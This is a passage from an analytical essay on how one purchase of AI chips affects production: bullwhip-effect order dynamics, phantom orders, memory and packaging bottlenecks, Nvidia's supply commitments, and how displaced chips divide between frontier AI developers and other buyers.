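Forecasting has a particularly clear effect on a single sale. Chen, Drezner and colleagues (2000), in *Quantifying the Bullwhip Effect in a Simple Supply Chain*, studied a retailer that forecasts demand with a moving average, and their chapter *The Bullwhip Effect* gives the derivation. In the simplest version, the retailer averages its sales over the last *p* weeks and sets its target at *L* times that average, where *L* is the lead time in weeks. Each order replaces last week's sales and moves the stock to the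 new target:

*order = last week's sales + (new target − old target)*

When the retailer updates the average, last week's sales come in and the sales from *p* weeks earlier drop out. The average changes by 1/*p* of the difference between them, and the target by *L*/*p* of it. The order is therefore

*order = (1 + L/p) × last week's sales − (L/p) × sales p weeks before that*

One extra sale raises the retailer's next order by 1 + *L*/*p* units and lowers the order *p* weeks later by *L*/*p*, where *L* is the lead time in weeks and *p* is the number of weeks in the sales average. With a lead time of six weeks and a three-week average, the next order rises by three units. One unit replaces the one sold. The retailer adds the other two because the sale raises the average by a third of a unit a week, and it wants six weeks of stock at that rate. Three weeks later the sale drops out of the average,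 so the retailer orders two fewer units.

| Week | Change in the order placed that week | Change in stock on the shelf |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (the sale) | None | 1 fewer |
| 1 | 3 more | 1 fewer |
| 4 | 2 fewer | 1 fewer |
| 7 (the larger order arrives) | None | 2 more |
| 10 (the smaller order arrives) | None | No change |

The sale ultimately adds one unit to total orders, for any *L* and *p*. Over any period, total orders equal total sales plus the change in the target between the start and the end, and once the sale has dropped out of the forecast, the target is back where it would have been. The same is true if the retailer uses a weighted average that gradually gives older weeks less weight. With a weight of 0.3 on the latest week and the same six-week lead time, the next order rises by 2.8 units, and later orders are lower by shrinking amounts that add up to 1.8.

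The formula sometimes gives a negative order after a slump in sales. Chen and colleagues unrealistically assume that the retailer can then return units for free, but their simulations suggest that this assumption makes little difference to their results. A retailer that can't return units can order fewer later, so its total orders are the same as long as it stays in business and the product keeps selling.

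For a training run with a fixed date, the timing in the table matters as much as the total. A factory that builds to order would have three more chips to make after week 1, but its order in week 4 would be two chips smaller. Someone who counted orders in week 2 would conclude that one sale leads to three chips. If the retailer is short of stock, the sale leaves one fewer chip for another developer who looks in week 5, but two more for one who looks in week 8.

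The swings are larger further up the chain. If the retailer's supplier uses the same rule with the same numbers, and sees only the retailer's orders, one sale leads it to order nine more units, then twelve fewer, then four more, again a net of one. When sales in different weeks are independent, the variance of the retailer's orders is 1 + 2*L*/*p* + 2*L*²/*p*² times the variance of its sales, or 13 times with these numbers. The variance of the supplier's orders is at least 169 times that of the retailer's sales, or 41 times if the retailer shares its sales figures and the supplier forecasts from those instead. Averaging sales over 24 weeks instead of three makes the swings much smaller, so that one sale adds 1.25 units to the retailer's next order and later takes away 0.25.

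A change in lead times can also change orders when customers buy no more than before, and sellers often have to forecast lead times as well as demand. *The impact of stochastic lead times on the bullwhip effect* (Michna, Disney and Nielsen, 2017) extends the moving-average analysis to this case. Suppose a distributor sells 100 chips a week and comes to expect a lead time of ten weeks instead of six. Its target rises by 400 chips, and so does its next order. With swings like this, nobody could pick out the effect of one sale in a chip maker's order book, but the distributor still replaces the chip it sold.

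Suppliers can track their resellers' sales as well as their orders. By the 1990s IBM, HP and Apple required resellers to report what they had sold on to customers. Nvidia seems to have comparable information about gaming cards. On Nvidia's *Q3 2026 Earnings Call* (2025), held that November, chief financial officer Colette Kress said that sales to end customers were robust and that stocks held by distributors and shops were normal. The hobbyist's card is probably counted in Nvidia's sales data, but it would be impossible to notice in a gaming business that brought in $4.3 billion that quarter.

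### When no replacement follows

The long-run pass-through of one depends on unsold units staying useful until somebody buys them. Simchi-Levi describes a ski-wear company, SnowTime, whose unsold jackets don't keep their value. It can produce a jacket design only once, before the season, at $80 a jacket. It sells the jackets for $125 and gets $20 for each one left over. If the company has made too many, an extra sale means one fewer jacket sold off for $20. If it has made too few, another customer goes without. Either way, SnowTime makes no more jackets that season, so pass-through is zero. If leftover jackets were still good the following winter, an extra sale would leave one fewer to carry over and could lead the company to make one more. The paper T-shirts in Budolfson's example couldn't be carried over either.

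Something similar happened to Nvidia's H20, a chip designed for China to comply with American export limits. On 9 April 2025 the US government told Nvidia that it would need a licence to ship the H20 there. Nvidia had sold $4.6 billion of H20s that quarter before the new requirement, and took a $4.5 billion charge for excess inventory and purchase obligations (Nvidia 2025). If a Chinese company had bought one more H20 in early April, Nvidia would have had one fewer to write off and no reason to make a replacement. Pass-through for that sale would have been about zero, but the sale could still have added a chip to the number in use, which is what matters for a training run. The same applies to any purchase from stock that would otherwise be scrapped.

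Part of the $4.5 billion charge covered Nvidia's obligations to suppliers, so the figure doesn't measure how many chips went to waste. Fortune (2025) reported in June that Nvidia had first expected a charge of $5.5 billion but saved about $1 billion by reusing materials. In May, chief executive Jensen Huang described the written-off stock as inventory that ["cannot be sold or repurposed"]. But Fortune (2025) reported in August that Nvidia had sold some of it outside China by late July, for a benefit of $180 million.

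Chips usually become obsolete because newer ones replace them, not because a government order closes their main market overnight. Nvidia brings out new chips every year, so sellers always risk being left with old ones. Yet Kress said in November 2025 that the older Hopper generation had brought in about $2 billion in its thirteenth quarter on sale. While older chips sell this well, I would lower the pass-through estimate only slightly to account for scrapping. For example, if there is a 10% chance that a chip would otherwise have been scrapped, and the seller replaces it in every other case, the expected pass-through is 0.9.

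A sale also doesn't lead to an extra chip being made while factories are at full output, because the distributor's replacement order only joins a queue. The sale can't increase production until someone adds capacity, and the order may or may not contribute to that.

A contract for a fixed quantity has a similar effect. A distributor that has agreed to take exactly 10,000 cards this year will receive 10,000 however many it sells. An extra sale leaves it with one fewer card in stock at the end of the year and can't affect production before next year's contract. If the parties negotiate that contract in round thousands, there is again a threshold.

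A retailer that dismisses a single sale as noise still replaces the unit it sold. Its forecast and target stock stay the same, but it has one unit fewer on the shelf, so its next order is one unit larger. Ignoring the sale in the forecast removes the temporary *L*/*p* and leaves the replacement. Pass-through falls below one only if the company also ignores its stock, for example by producing to a plan that it never corrects for unsold units. A plan like that is hard to keep up for long with an expensive product that doesn't spoil.

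### Orders that buyers can take back

Some orders let the buyer change them later, so the order and the purchase can affect production at different times. Suppose a developer has an option to buy 10,000 more chips on agreed terms. If the supplier reserved capacity for them when it signed the contract, production responded then, and using the option later adds little production. If the supplier reserved nothing, using the option works like placing a new order. A right to reschedule lets the developer add a rack for March and delay another from June to September, which changes when it has the chips but not how many it buys.

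A right to return unsold goods is a cancellation right that applies after delivery. In one version of the SnowTime example, a distributor buys the jackets for $80 and can return unsold ones for $55. This right makes a large order less risky for the distributor, so the manufacturer can't treat the size of an order as evidence of what customers will buy.

Cancellation matters most in a shortage. Suppose two developers each need 1,000 chips, and a supplier with only 1,500 divides them in proportion to the orders it receives. If both order what they need, each gets 750. If one orders 2,000 instead, it gets the 1,000 it needs and the other gets 500. Each developer therefore has a reason to order 2,000. If both do, each gets 750 again, but the supplier has orders for 4,000 chips from buyers who need 2,000. A buyer can also inflate demand by placing duplicate orders with several suppliers, taking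 the first delivery and cancelling the rest.

Lee and colleagues give several examples from electronics. In the 1980s, computer makers' orders for memory chips shot up although consumption had not. When Hewlett-Packard rationed its LaserJet III printer, it couldn't tell real demand from "phantom orders". Many resellers cancelled once supplies improved, and HP lost millions of dollars on excess stock and unnecessary capacity. Motorola ran short of mobile phones at Christmas in 1992 and 1993, so distributors overordered heavily towards the end of 1994. The company reported record fourth-quarter earnings, but its shares then fell almost 10% when investors realised that dealers had more phones than they could sell.

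HP's unnecessary capacity shows how a phantom order, placed for something nobody wants, can change production. The supplier bases its plans on the orders it holds on the day it commits to them. A phantom order held that day can lead the supplier to pay for machines and materials, and a cancellation a month later may come too late to stop the spending. A real order that arrives the day after has to wait for the next plan. Suppliers that have lost orders to cancellation before may also plan for fewer chips than customers order. If a supplier expects half of all orders to disappear and plans for the other half, a firm order for a 72-chip rack raises its plan by only 36 chips, as would a phantom order for the same rack.

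In August 2025, Nvidia estimated that it could ship $2 billion to $5 billion of H20 accelerators to China that quarter if political obstacles were removed. It doubted this demand enough to leave H20 sales to China out of its forecast. Actual H20 sales came to about $50 million. On Nvidia's November call, Kress said that sizable purchase orders "never materialized", which she attributed to geopolitics and growing competition in China. The buyers weren't cancelling duplicate orders, so this was not double ordering.

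For its other chips, Nvidia described conditions in which double ordering would make sense for a buyer. Kress said that the cloud companies were sold out, but also that the GPUs already installed were fully utilised, which is evidence against stockpiling. Nvidia has an interest in making demand look solid, and neither statement shows how many outstanding orders buyers would keep if supply caught up.

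Huang said on the same call that suppliers plan around Nvidia's forecasts and take them seriously because Nvidia has the money to honour them. "We're not making up the offtake", he added, meaning the amount customers will take. Nvidia's contractual commitments to buy components and capacity had just risen by 63% in a quarter. If suppliers build to Nvidia's forecast, a phantom order can lead them to add capacity as long as Nvidia believes it. A real order that Nvidia had already allowed for doesn't change what they build until a later forecast.

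## What limits accelerator production

Even if an order gets through shops, distributors and cancellations, the chip still has to be made. To finish a leading accelerator, TSMC needs advanced logic dies, high-bandwidth memory and advanced packaging capacity. All three have been in tight supply since 2023, according to Epoch AI, and the scarcest one limits how many chips can be made.

### How the inputs join in one chip

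Logic dies, which TSMC cuts from silicon wafers, do the arithmetic. High-bandwidth memory (HBM), made of stacked memory chips, holds data and feeds it to the logic dies at high speed. Packaging joins the two. TSMC's packaging process, CoWoS (chip-on-wafer-on-substrate), places them side by side on a thin layer of silicon wiring because ordinary packaging can't fit enough connections between them.

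Making an accelerator takes time even when nothing is in short supply. Epoch AI estimates that TSMC makes the logic dies about 16 weeks before the finished chip ships and packages them about 8 weeks before, by which time the HBM must have arrived. If production starts from a blank wafer on the day of the order, the chip therefore ships about four months later. If a developer orders chips ten weeks before a training run starts, only those already in stock or partly built can arrive in time.

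Each chip needs all three inputs, so

*chips made = the smallest of (chips that the logic dies allow, chips that the HBM allows, chips that the packaging allows)*

Suppose that in one month there are enough logic dies for 120,000 chips, enough HBM for 100,000 and enough packaging capacity for 110,000. TSMC can finish 100,000 chips. The spare dies go into storage, while the unused packaging time is lost. If there is enough HBM for 130,000 chips the next month and the other supplies stay the same, output rises to only 110,000, because packaging is now the scarcest input. The stored dies would raise output only if dies became the scarcest input.

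During a memory shortage, a purchase adds a chip to total output only if it leads somebody to make more HBM or to use the existing HBM differently. Designers have some choice about how much HBM each chip uses. Nvidia's B300 carries 288 GB and its older H200 141 GB, so the memory in one B300 would be enough for two H200s. Making two H200s instead of one B300 would raise the number of chips, but not necessarily the amount of computing power.

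### Which input has been scarcest

Companies don't publish how much of each input goes into AI chips, so Epoch AI estimated it for 2025. It started from estimated chip sales by Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon and added changes in Nvidia's and AMD's inventories. It converted the totals into wafers, HBM and packaging using each chip's specifications and the share of dies that work, then divided by world supply, shifting the supply period to allow for manufacturing time. Where a number was uncertain, Epoch AI drew it at random many times from a plausible range and reported the median result.

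The four designers together used over 90% of the world's CoWoS capacity and HBM supply, but only about 12% of its advanced logic output. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026) puts their share at about 11% for logic and 80 to 85% for CoWoS after TSMC expanded CoWoS capacity during 2025.

A large share of supply going to the chip designers is better evidence of scarcity for packaging than for memory, because Epoch AI measured the two supplies differently. For CoWoS, it used analysts' estimates of capacity, about 600,000 wafers over the period, so a share above 90% leaves little room for idle machines. For HBM, it used the memory maker Micron's estimates of total spending, $18 billion in 2024 and $35 billion in 2025. Nearly all HBM goes into AI chips, so the designers' share of that spending could be high even if memory makers had idle production lines.

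The designers' share of HBM also rose in early 2025 partly because Chinese buyers left the market. Chinese companies had stockpiled HBM in late 2024, before new American export controls took effect. Samsung alone shipped them an estimated 7 million stacks that December, and the controls then blocked most sales to China.

The behaviour of buyers and sellers is more convincing evidence of a memory shortage. Epoch AI reported that all three HBM makers had effectively sold out by May 2026. By then, large customers had also reportedly offered to pay for new production lines at SK Hynix and the ASML lithography machines to equip them, which they would have had little reason to do if there were spare capacity to buy.

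Packaging was the main bottleneck in late 2024 and early 2025, when the four designers took nearly all of TSMC's CoWoS output. TSMC raised its packaging capacity from 35,000–40,000 wafers a month at the end of 2024 to 65,000–75,000 a month at the end of 2025, and memory became the tighter constraint. The exact timing of this shift is uncertain because Epoch AI considers its quarterly estimates less reliable than its annual ones.

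Memory was still the main concern in late 2026. In August, Nvidia expected the memory bottleneck to last through January 2028, the end of its fiscal 2028, according to CIO Dive. Epoch AI estimates that memory's share of the four designers' component spending rose from 52% in early 2024 to 63% in late 2025, partly because newer chips carry more memory.

Logic has been less of a constraint. The factories were busy, but most of their output went into phones, PCs and other products, so AI chip designers could get more capacity by outbidding those customers. That gets harder as AI's share of output grows. Nvidia's new Rubin chips use TSMC's 3-nanometre process, and Epoch AI expects advanced logic to become a more serious bottleneck over the next few years.

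The hobbyist's gaming card uses neither HBM nor CoWoS, so it competes with AI chips mainly for memory makers' production capacity. Nvidia's *CFO Commentary on Second Quarter Fiscal 2027 Results* attributes slower consumer PC sales partly to high memory prices.

### How far ahead Nvidia has reserved supply

Nvidia's supply commitments, its contracts for future components and capacity, were $50.3 billion in October 2025, according to Nvidia's *Q3FY26 CFO Commentary*, and $119 billion at the end of April 2026. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion* (2026) reports that they then rose to $279 billion in July and $390 billion in October. Nvidia attributed the July and October increases mainly to memory purchases.

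Nvidia's fiscal 2028 runs from about February 2027 to January 2028. The schedule of payments changed a good deal in the three months to October:

| Payment due | Commitments on 26 July 2026 | Commitments on 25 October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Rest of fiscal 2027 | $92 billion | $69 billion |
| Fiscal 2028 | $87 billion | $203 billion |
| Fiscal 2029 | $88 billion | $92 billion |
| Fiscal 2030 and later | $12 billion | $26 billion |
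| Total | $279 billion | $390 billion |

The amount due in fiscal 2028 more than doubled, while Nvidia raised its forecast of revenue growth for that year only from about 70% to 75%. Most of the new commitments were therefore probably for supply that Nvidia already expected to need, and some of the increase may have come from higher memory prices. The rise in commitments from $279 billion to $390 billion does not imply 40% more chips.

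Nvidia seems to have arranged about as much supply for fiscal 2028 as its forecast requires. If it meets its forecast of $130 billion for the last quarter of fiscal 2027, its revenue for that year will be about $424 billion, and growth of 75% would bring fiscal 2028 revenue to about $741 billion. Nvidia expects a gross margin of 72 to 73%, which leaves costs of $200 billion to $208 billion. Its supply commitments due that year total $203 billion. This comparison is rough, because Nvidia will pay for some parts in one year and sell them in the next, and its costs include more than parts.

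These contracts leave some room for changes. Nvidia (2026) says in its quarterly filing for April that suppliers can buy materials according to criteria that Nvidia sets. In some cases, Nvidia can cancel, reschedule or adjust an agreement before it places firm orders, though this may cost it money. A commitment to a supplier also doesn't determine which customer gets the finished chips.

The firm part of these commitments works like the distributor's contract for exactly 10,000 cards, because the components arrive whether or not one more customer wants them. The adjustable part could respond to demand in a normal market. In a shortage, though, Nvidia has no reason to cancel memory orders because one customer dropped out, and a sold-out memory maker can't supply more because one customer joined. Production can stay the same in both cases.

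The commitments could also prove too large. In July 2026, Nvidia had a $2.1 billion liability for excess purchase obligations, less than 1% of its commitments at the time. If demand fell sharply, Nvidia would try to use the adjustable terms, and the size of customers' orders would matter again.

### How much stock is left

On Nvidia's results call in November 2026, Colette Kress, then interim chief executive as well as finance chief, said that demand for Nvidia's products continued to exceed supply, though a seller has an interest in saying this. In August, Nvidia had also called its forecast of 70% growth a "supply-constrained outlook", according to the transcript in Statementdog's *輝達 (NVDA) 2027 Q2 法說會逐字稿*.

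Nvidia held $31.6 billion of inventory on 26 July 2026, of which $6.9 billion was finished goods, $13.4 billion was work in process and $11.3 billion was raw materials (Nvidia, 2026). Its cost of revenue for the quarter was $24.1 billion, so the finished goods would have covered just under four weeks of sales at that rate. The same calculation for April gives almost six weeks.

Falling stocks of finished goods are consistent with a shortage but don't prove one. Nvidia was preparing to introduce Rubin that summer, and companies tend to run down their stock of an old product before releasing a new one. The figure also covers all of Nvidia's products, and some of the finished chips may already have had a buyer.

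The value of Nvidia's raw materials inventory tripled between January and July, from $3.8 billion. Epoch AI assumes in its estimates that Nvidia's raw materials for AI chips are mostly HBM. If so, Nvidia was stockpiling the scarcest input, and only a stock of that input can raise output during a shortage. But Nvidia would have bought the HBM for chips it already planned to make, so using it for an extra order would leave less for a later one.

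There are under four weeks of finished goods at this step, so the buffer is mostly waiting time rather than stock. A developer that orders another rack is more likely to wait longer in the queue, or take another buyer's place, than to get a rack that would otherwise have sat in a warehouse for months.

### How capacity grows

Lead times depend on what a buyer needs. Epoch AI made rough estimates of the time between planning an AI project and putting it to use, according to how much a developer invests in computing:

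| Main constraint | Developer's investment in computing | Estimated lead time |
|---|---|---|
| Renting GPUs | Under $30 million | About 0 |
| Buying GPUs | $30 million to $1 billion | About 6 months |
| Building a data centre | $3 billion | 1–2 years |
| Building a very large data centre or power plant | $10 billion to $30 billion | 2–3 years |
| Significantly upgrading a chip factory | $30 billion | 2 years |
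| Building a new leading-edge chip factory | $300 billion | 4–5 years |

The middle column shows the size of the developer's investment at which each constraint starts to matter, not the price of the factory or building. Renting takes almost no time because the cloud provider already owns the machines. Google Cloud lets customers reserve chips between six hours and three days ahead. Getting tens of thousands of GPUs takes longer, and Meta waited six months for an expansion of 10,000.

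Upgrading a factory takes about two years. The new equipment, which comes largely from ASML, takes 12 to 18 months to arrive, and the remaining time goes to installing it and raising the share of chips that work. A new factory also has to be built, which takes around three years for TSMC's in Arizona, and permits and preparation can add to that.

The table has no separate rows for HBM or packaging. TSMC nearly doubled its CoWoS packaging capacity in 2025, so packaging can evidently grow faster than a new chip factory can open. Memory supply seems slower to respond, since Nvidia forecast that the bottleneck would last until January 2028 even after signing very large contracts for more memory.

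Suppliers add capacity in large steps because a production line is expensive and produces little until most of its machines are working. Customers increasingly help pay for these steps. Kress said that Nvidia could give suppliers prepayments or other financial help to expand sooner. Hardwareluxx's *NVIDIA verdoppelt Umsatz und Gewinn* (2026) reports agreements worth almost $3 billion with Amkor and billions more in investment at SPIL, both packaging companies. Kinsus, which makes the substrates that chips sit on, will set aside more than 3.5 times as much capacity for Nvidia as before.

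A prepayment gives a supplier money for equipment and reduces the risk that a new production line will have no customers. It can therefore bring an expansion forward when the supplier doubts that demand will last. It helps much less when the supplier has already decided to expand and is waiting for ASML to deliver a machine, unless the money gets the supplier an earlier place in ASML's queue.

### Whose orders count

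A few large buyers account for much of the demand Nvidia sees. Hyperscalers, the companies that run the largest cloud data centres, provided $60.1 billion of its $107.6 billion data centre revenue in the quarter to October 2026. Five direct customers owed 70% of its unpaid bills in July. Their share of orders may differ, and some may be server builders that sell to many other companies. But each is large enough that Nvidia can discuss plans with it individually.

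Some of those plans reach years ahead. Nvidia (2026) announced on its August call that Amazon's cloud business, AWS, will deploy another 2 million GPUs between August 2026 and July 2028. Nvidia has also agreed to guarantee up to $105 billion for a data centre campus in Ohio that OpenAI will lease for 20 years. The first buildings should be ready in Nvidia's fiscal 2029, and each generation of chips installed there could amount to about 1.5 million GPUs. Nvidia can cite figures like these when it negotiates contracts with memory makers.

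The AWS plan alone would fill nearly 28,000 racks like the one the developer adds to its order. At SemiAnalysis's price estimate, a rack costs about as much as Nvidia earns in revenue every four minutes. Nvidia's forecast for the following quarter has a margin of error of 3%, or $3.9 billion, either way. That amount would buy more than 1,100 racks, so nobody planning a factory could detect the effect of one more.

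An order can still affect a decision even if nobody notices it. If Nvidia totaled its orders and requested exactly that many parts from suppliers, the rack would count toward the total, and the threshold argument would apply as it does to Kagan's butcher. The shortage is a bigger obstacle than the rack's size, because for now the order only lengthens the queue.

Hedden suggests that a producer might deliberately keep a margin between demand and the next threshold. Memory makers that have sold out have no such margin. But another purchase doesn't necessarily have a high expected effect, because by late 2026 earlier orders had already pushed demand past the point at which these makers would want to expand. One more order can't trigger that decision, and how fast they expand depends on equipment deliveries and construction.

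Buying the rack could have more effect on later capacity. A memory maker deciding in 2026 whether to build a line for 2029 has to judge whether demand will last, partly from Nvidia's sales and outstanding orders. If capacity plans rise in step with those totals, the purchase could eventually add close to 72 chips to expected production. But those chips would take about two years to arrive from an upgraded factory, or four to five from a new one, which is too late for a training run that the developer wants to start next year.

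## Whether a purchase adds a chip or takes one from another buyer

If a developer orders another rack of 72 chips while the factories are full, other buyers will have 72 fewer chips once it arrives. If the factories can expand production, some or all of the 72 chips will add to the total supply. How many do so depends partly on whether prices rise to balance supply and demand or buyers wait their turn. The effect on AI training also depends on which buyers end up with fewer chips.

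### When the price adjusts

The supply elasticity, *Es*, is the percentage by which producers raise output when the price rises by 1%. The demand elasticity, *Ed*, is the percentage by which buyers cut their purchases after the same rise. Economists usually write the demand elasticity as a negative number, but this section uses only its size.

Suppose a new buyer adds *x*% to demand and will buy whatever the price. The price then rises by some percentage *p*, which draws out more production and makes other buyers cut back. It stops rising when the two responses together free enough chips for the new buyer:

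*(Es × p) + (Ed × p) = x*

The price therefore rises by *x* / (*Es* + *Ed*) percent. Production rises by *Es* times that, so

*share of the purchase met by new production = Es / (Es + Ed)*

The remaining share, *Ed* / (*Es* + *Ed*), comes from other buyers. As an illustration, take a market of 10 million chips a year and a new buyer who wants 100,000, or 1% of the total:

| | *Es* = 0.1, *Ed* = 1 | *Es* = 2, *Ed* = 1 |
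|---|---|---|
| Rise in price | 0.91% | 0.33% |
| Extra chips made | 9,000 | 67,000 |
| Chips other buyers give up | 91,000 | 33,000 |
| Share met by new production | 0.09 | 0.67 |

The left-hand column is a guess at the short run, when factories are nearly full and a higher price mostly changes who gets the chips. The right-hand column is a guess at the long run, after suppliers have had several years to install new production lines. A demand elasticity of 1 describes buyers with fixed budgets, who buy about 1% fewer chips when each chip costs 1% more.

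Only the ratio of the two elasticities affects the split. Adding 0.76 birds per chicken bought implies that chicken supply responds about three times as strongly to price as demand does. For chips in a shortage, the ratio is probably far lower, but a small supply elasticity doesn't guarantee that only a small share of the purchase comes from new production. If buyers are so keen that *Ed* is also 0.1, the share is half, because the price must rise by 5% to balance the market. If supply can't respond at all, the share is zero however keen the buyers are.

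The long-run value applies to demand that lasts. One purchase in 2026 won't keep the price up until 2030, though some buyers who went without will still want chips the following year, so part of the demand carries over.

The formula also assumes that producers take the market price as given, but Nvidia has considerable control over its own. In the textbook case of a single seller with a constant cost per chip and a straight-line demand curve, one extra unit of demand raises output by only half a unit, because the seller responds partly by raising the price. Competing sellers with the same costs would supply the whole unit. Nvidia has rivals, so its response is somewhere in between, and the 0.67 could be too high even with plenty of time to build.

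### When buyers wait instead

Sellers don't always raise prices enough to end a shortage. Suppose the factories finish 100,000 chips a month, customers have already ordered all the chips the factories can make in the next year, and the price stays the same. If a developer orders another rack of 72 chips, the factories still finish the same number of chips by any date in that year. Once the rack arrives, other buyers have 72 fewer chips than they would have had, so displacement is one for one. Everyone behind that order in the queue waits about half an hour longer, the time it takes to make 72 chips.

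The shortfall moves down the queue from buyer to buyer. If capacity eventually grows enough to clear the queue, the factories will have made 72 more chips than they would have without the purchase, so pass-through is one, but delayed. If a buyer near the back cancels before then, or a newer model replaces the chip, some of the 72 may never be made.

A higher list price may not shorten the queue much. If the seller honours prices already agreed with customers, the increase affects only people who have yet to order. The other customers are still displaced through longer waits rather than higher prices.

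The seller's rule for dividing its chips determines who waits. If it fills orders in the sequence they arrived, a new order delays only later ones, so a developer that signed a contract last year loses nothing. If it divides output in proportion to orders, every other customer loses a little. When orders are twice supply, for example, the buyer of one extra 72-chip rack gets about 36 chips, and a developer with 10% of all orders loses about 3.6 of them. If the seller favours certain customers, the others lose chips or wait longer.

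There is little evidence of how Nvidia ranks its customers. Huang (2026), in *Statement of Jensen Huang*, told the Senate Banking Committee that America should get the most advanced chips first and have access to more of them than any other country. That principle ranks countries and leaves open how Nvidia ranks two American customers. Long agreements such as the one with AWS probably settle part of the delivery order years ahead.

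There is better evidence that chips one buyer can't get currently go to another. In November 2026 the US government restricted sales to foreign data centres that serve Chinese customers remotely. The investment bank Jefferies forecast that this might cut Nvidia's data centre revenue by $44 billion to $62 billion the next year, according to The Vanguard USA's *Nvidia Stops Shipping Licensed H200 Chips to China* (2026), which cites TechCrunch. Colette Kress replied that the backlog for chips such as Vera Rubin was so large that the rules wouldn't affect total revenue.

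Jefferies' range is about 6 to 8% of the fiscal 2028 revenue implied by Nvidia's own growth forecast. If Nvidia can lose that many orders without selling less, other customers must be buying those chips, and they would have gone without if the orders had stayed. Kress's answer came the day after bad news and is weaker evidence than a year of sales figures would be, but it can be tested against those figures.

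Epoch AI reports that the rental price of a GPU-hour had risen about 30% in 2026 as of May. So the same shortage can push a chip buyer back in the queue and price a renter out of the market.

### Which buyers lose out

A displaced chip matters most for frontier training if a frontier developer would have had it. Epoch AI estimated in May 2026 that OpenAI used around 10 to 15% of the world's operational AI compute at the end of 2025. In September, it published estimates for all five of the largest frontier developers, in H100-equivalents. The last two columns divide its medians by its higher and lower figures for the compute then in operation, which depend on how long installation takes:

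| Developer | Median, December 2025 | 90% interval | Share of 16 million | Share of 12 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million | 11% | 15% |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million | 10% | 13% |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million | 7% | 10% |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million | 6% | 8% |
| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | 0.62 million | 0.55–0.70 million | 4% | 5% |
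| Sum of the medians | 6.13 million | | 38% | 51% |

The intervals for Google DeepMind and Meta are wide because outsiders don't know how much of each parent company's hardware goes to its frontier lab. Google says about half of its machine-learning compute goes to its cloud business, and Meta uses many of its GPUs to choose which posts and ads to show users. The medians add up to about half of the lower world total and well under half of the higher one.

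These are shares of all the chips in use. A developer that grows faster than the industry takes a larger share of new chips than it has of existing ones. If OpenAI's compute quadruples in 2026 while the world's triples, roughly the rates Epoch AI expected, OpenAI will take about 15 to 22% of the chips added that year.

Even this doesn't give the chance that an extra purchase takes a chip from OpenAI, because that depends on which buyers cut back when the price or the wait rises slightly. Suppose a frontier developer would pay $100,000 for a chip and a small cloud company would pay $40,100, and the price rises from $40,000 to $40,200. The cloud company stops buying, while the developer buys as many chips as before, however large its market share.

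With several groups of buyers, the loss divides in this way:

*a group's share of the displaced chips = (its share of purchases × its demand elasticity) / (the same product, summed over all groups)*

Suppose, for illustration, that frontier developers buy 45% of new chips and have a demand elasticity of 0.3, while all other buyers take 55% and have an elasticity of 1.5. Multiplying each share by its elasticity gives 0.135 and 0.825, so 14% of the chips displaced by a new purchase come from frontier developers. If the supply elasticity is 0.1, a non-frontier buyer who purchases 100 chips gets about 9 from new production, 78 from other non-frontier buyers and 13 from frontier developers. If the seller instead rationed chips in proportion to orders, frontier developers would lose 45.

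With the same numbers, if a frontier developer buys 100 chips, about 9 are new and 78 come from buyers outside the frontier group, so frontier developers as a whole gain 87. The other 13 come from within the group, including from rivals that may be closer to finishing a run. A frontier developer's purchase can therefore concentrate compute among frontier developers while adding very little to the world's total.

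Frontier developers seem willing to pay a lot. Anthropic agreed to rent all of xAI's Colossus 1 data centre, about 300,000 H100-equivalents, and part of Colossus 2 for up to $15 billion a year. Epoch AI notes that this is more than Anthropic spent on all its compute in 2025, and that the price may include a large premium. But OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, testified that the company would spend $50 billion on compute in 2026. If that budget is fixed, a 30% price rise cuts what OpenAI can buy by 23%, which makes it about as sensitive to price as the average buyer in the first table. A company whose revenue and funding are growing quickly can probably find more money, so an elasticity below 1 seems more likely, but 0.3 is a guess.

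Some displacement also happens inside companies. If Google receives fewer chips than it wanted, it can rent fewer to cloud customers, give fewer to DeepMind or use fewer for recommendations. The marginal use is whichever one Google cuts, and we can't tell which one that is from how Google divides its compute on average.

Epoch AI gives a reason to expect more of the displacement to fall on frontier developers later. If the two largest developers started with 20% of the world's compute and their share grew by a third each year, they would have about 40% after two and a half years and about 80% after five. Their share can't grow at that rate indefinitely, but as it rises, there are fewer other buyers left to displace.

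### A loss now and more capacity later

An outsider's purchase can first delay a frontier developer and later help it, if the purchase leads suppliers to build capacity that outlasts the extra demand. A rise in long-run supply is not enough by itself to help the developer. With *Es* at 2 and *Ed* at 1, an outsider who keeps buying 100 extra chips a year causes suppliers to make about 67 more and leaves everyone else with about 33 fewer, a smaller loss than in the short run. Other buyers gain only if the outsider's demand later falls while the factories remain, if the expansion makes chips cheaper to produce, or if suppliers build more than the extra demand required.

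Suppose an outsider buys 1,000 extra chips in 2027 and none after that. Suppliers think some of this demand will last, so they build capacity for another 300 chips a year, which starts producing in 2029. With the elasticities from the two-group example, frontier developers get about 127 fewer chips in 2027. From 2029 they get about 38 more each year, because the new output lowers the price a little.

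Since the start of 2027, frontier developers have bought 127 fewer chips by the end of 2028 than they would have without the purchase, and 51 fewer by the end of 2030. They move ahead during 2032. The purchase can therefore only delay a training run planned for 2028, but it might slightly help one planned for 2033. The figure of 300 is an assumption with no evidence behind it. If suppliers see the purchase as a one-off and build nothing in response, there is no later gain.

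A chip sold in 2032 will also be much faster than one sold in 2027, so counting chips understates the value of the later ones. The count also leaves out what a developer could have learned in the meantime from experiments on the 127 chips it didn't get.

### Chip sales to China

American politicians have argued about displacement since 2025, usually over whether an Nvidia chip sold to China is one that an American company doesn't get. The GAIN AI Act, a bill championed by Senator Jim Banks, would have given US companies first claim on AI chips before Nvidia and others could send them to China. Nvidia denied that its sales abroad deprived American customers of chips. With White House support, it led a lobbying effort that got the measure removed from the 2025 defence bill, according to Eastland, in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia*.

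The two positions rest on different assumptions about the market. If chips for China and chips for America need the same scarce parts, each export delays an American order, just as the extra rack does. If the exported model comes from stock that Americans don't want, or from a production line that would otherwise be idle, the export takes no chips from American buyers. Nvidia's denial could have been true in one quarter and false in the next, because these conditions can change.

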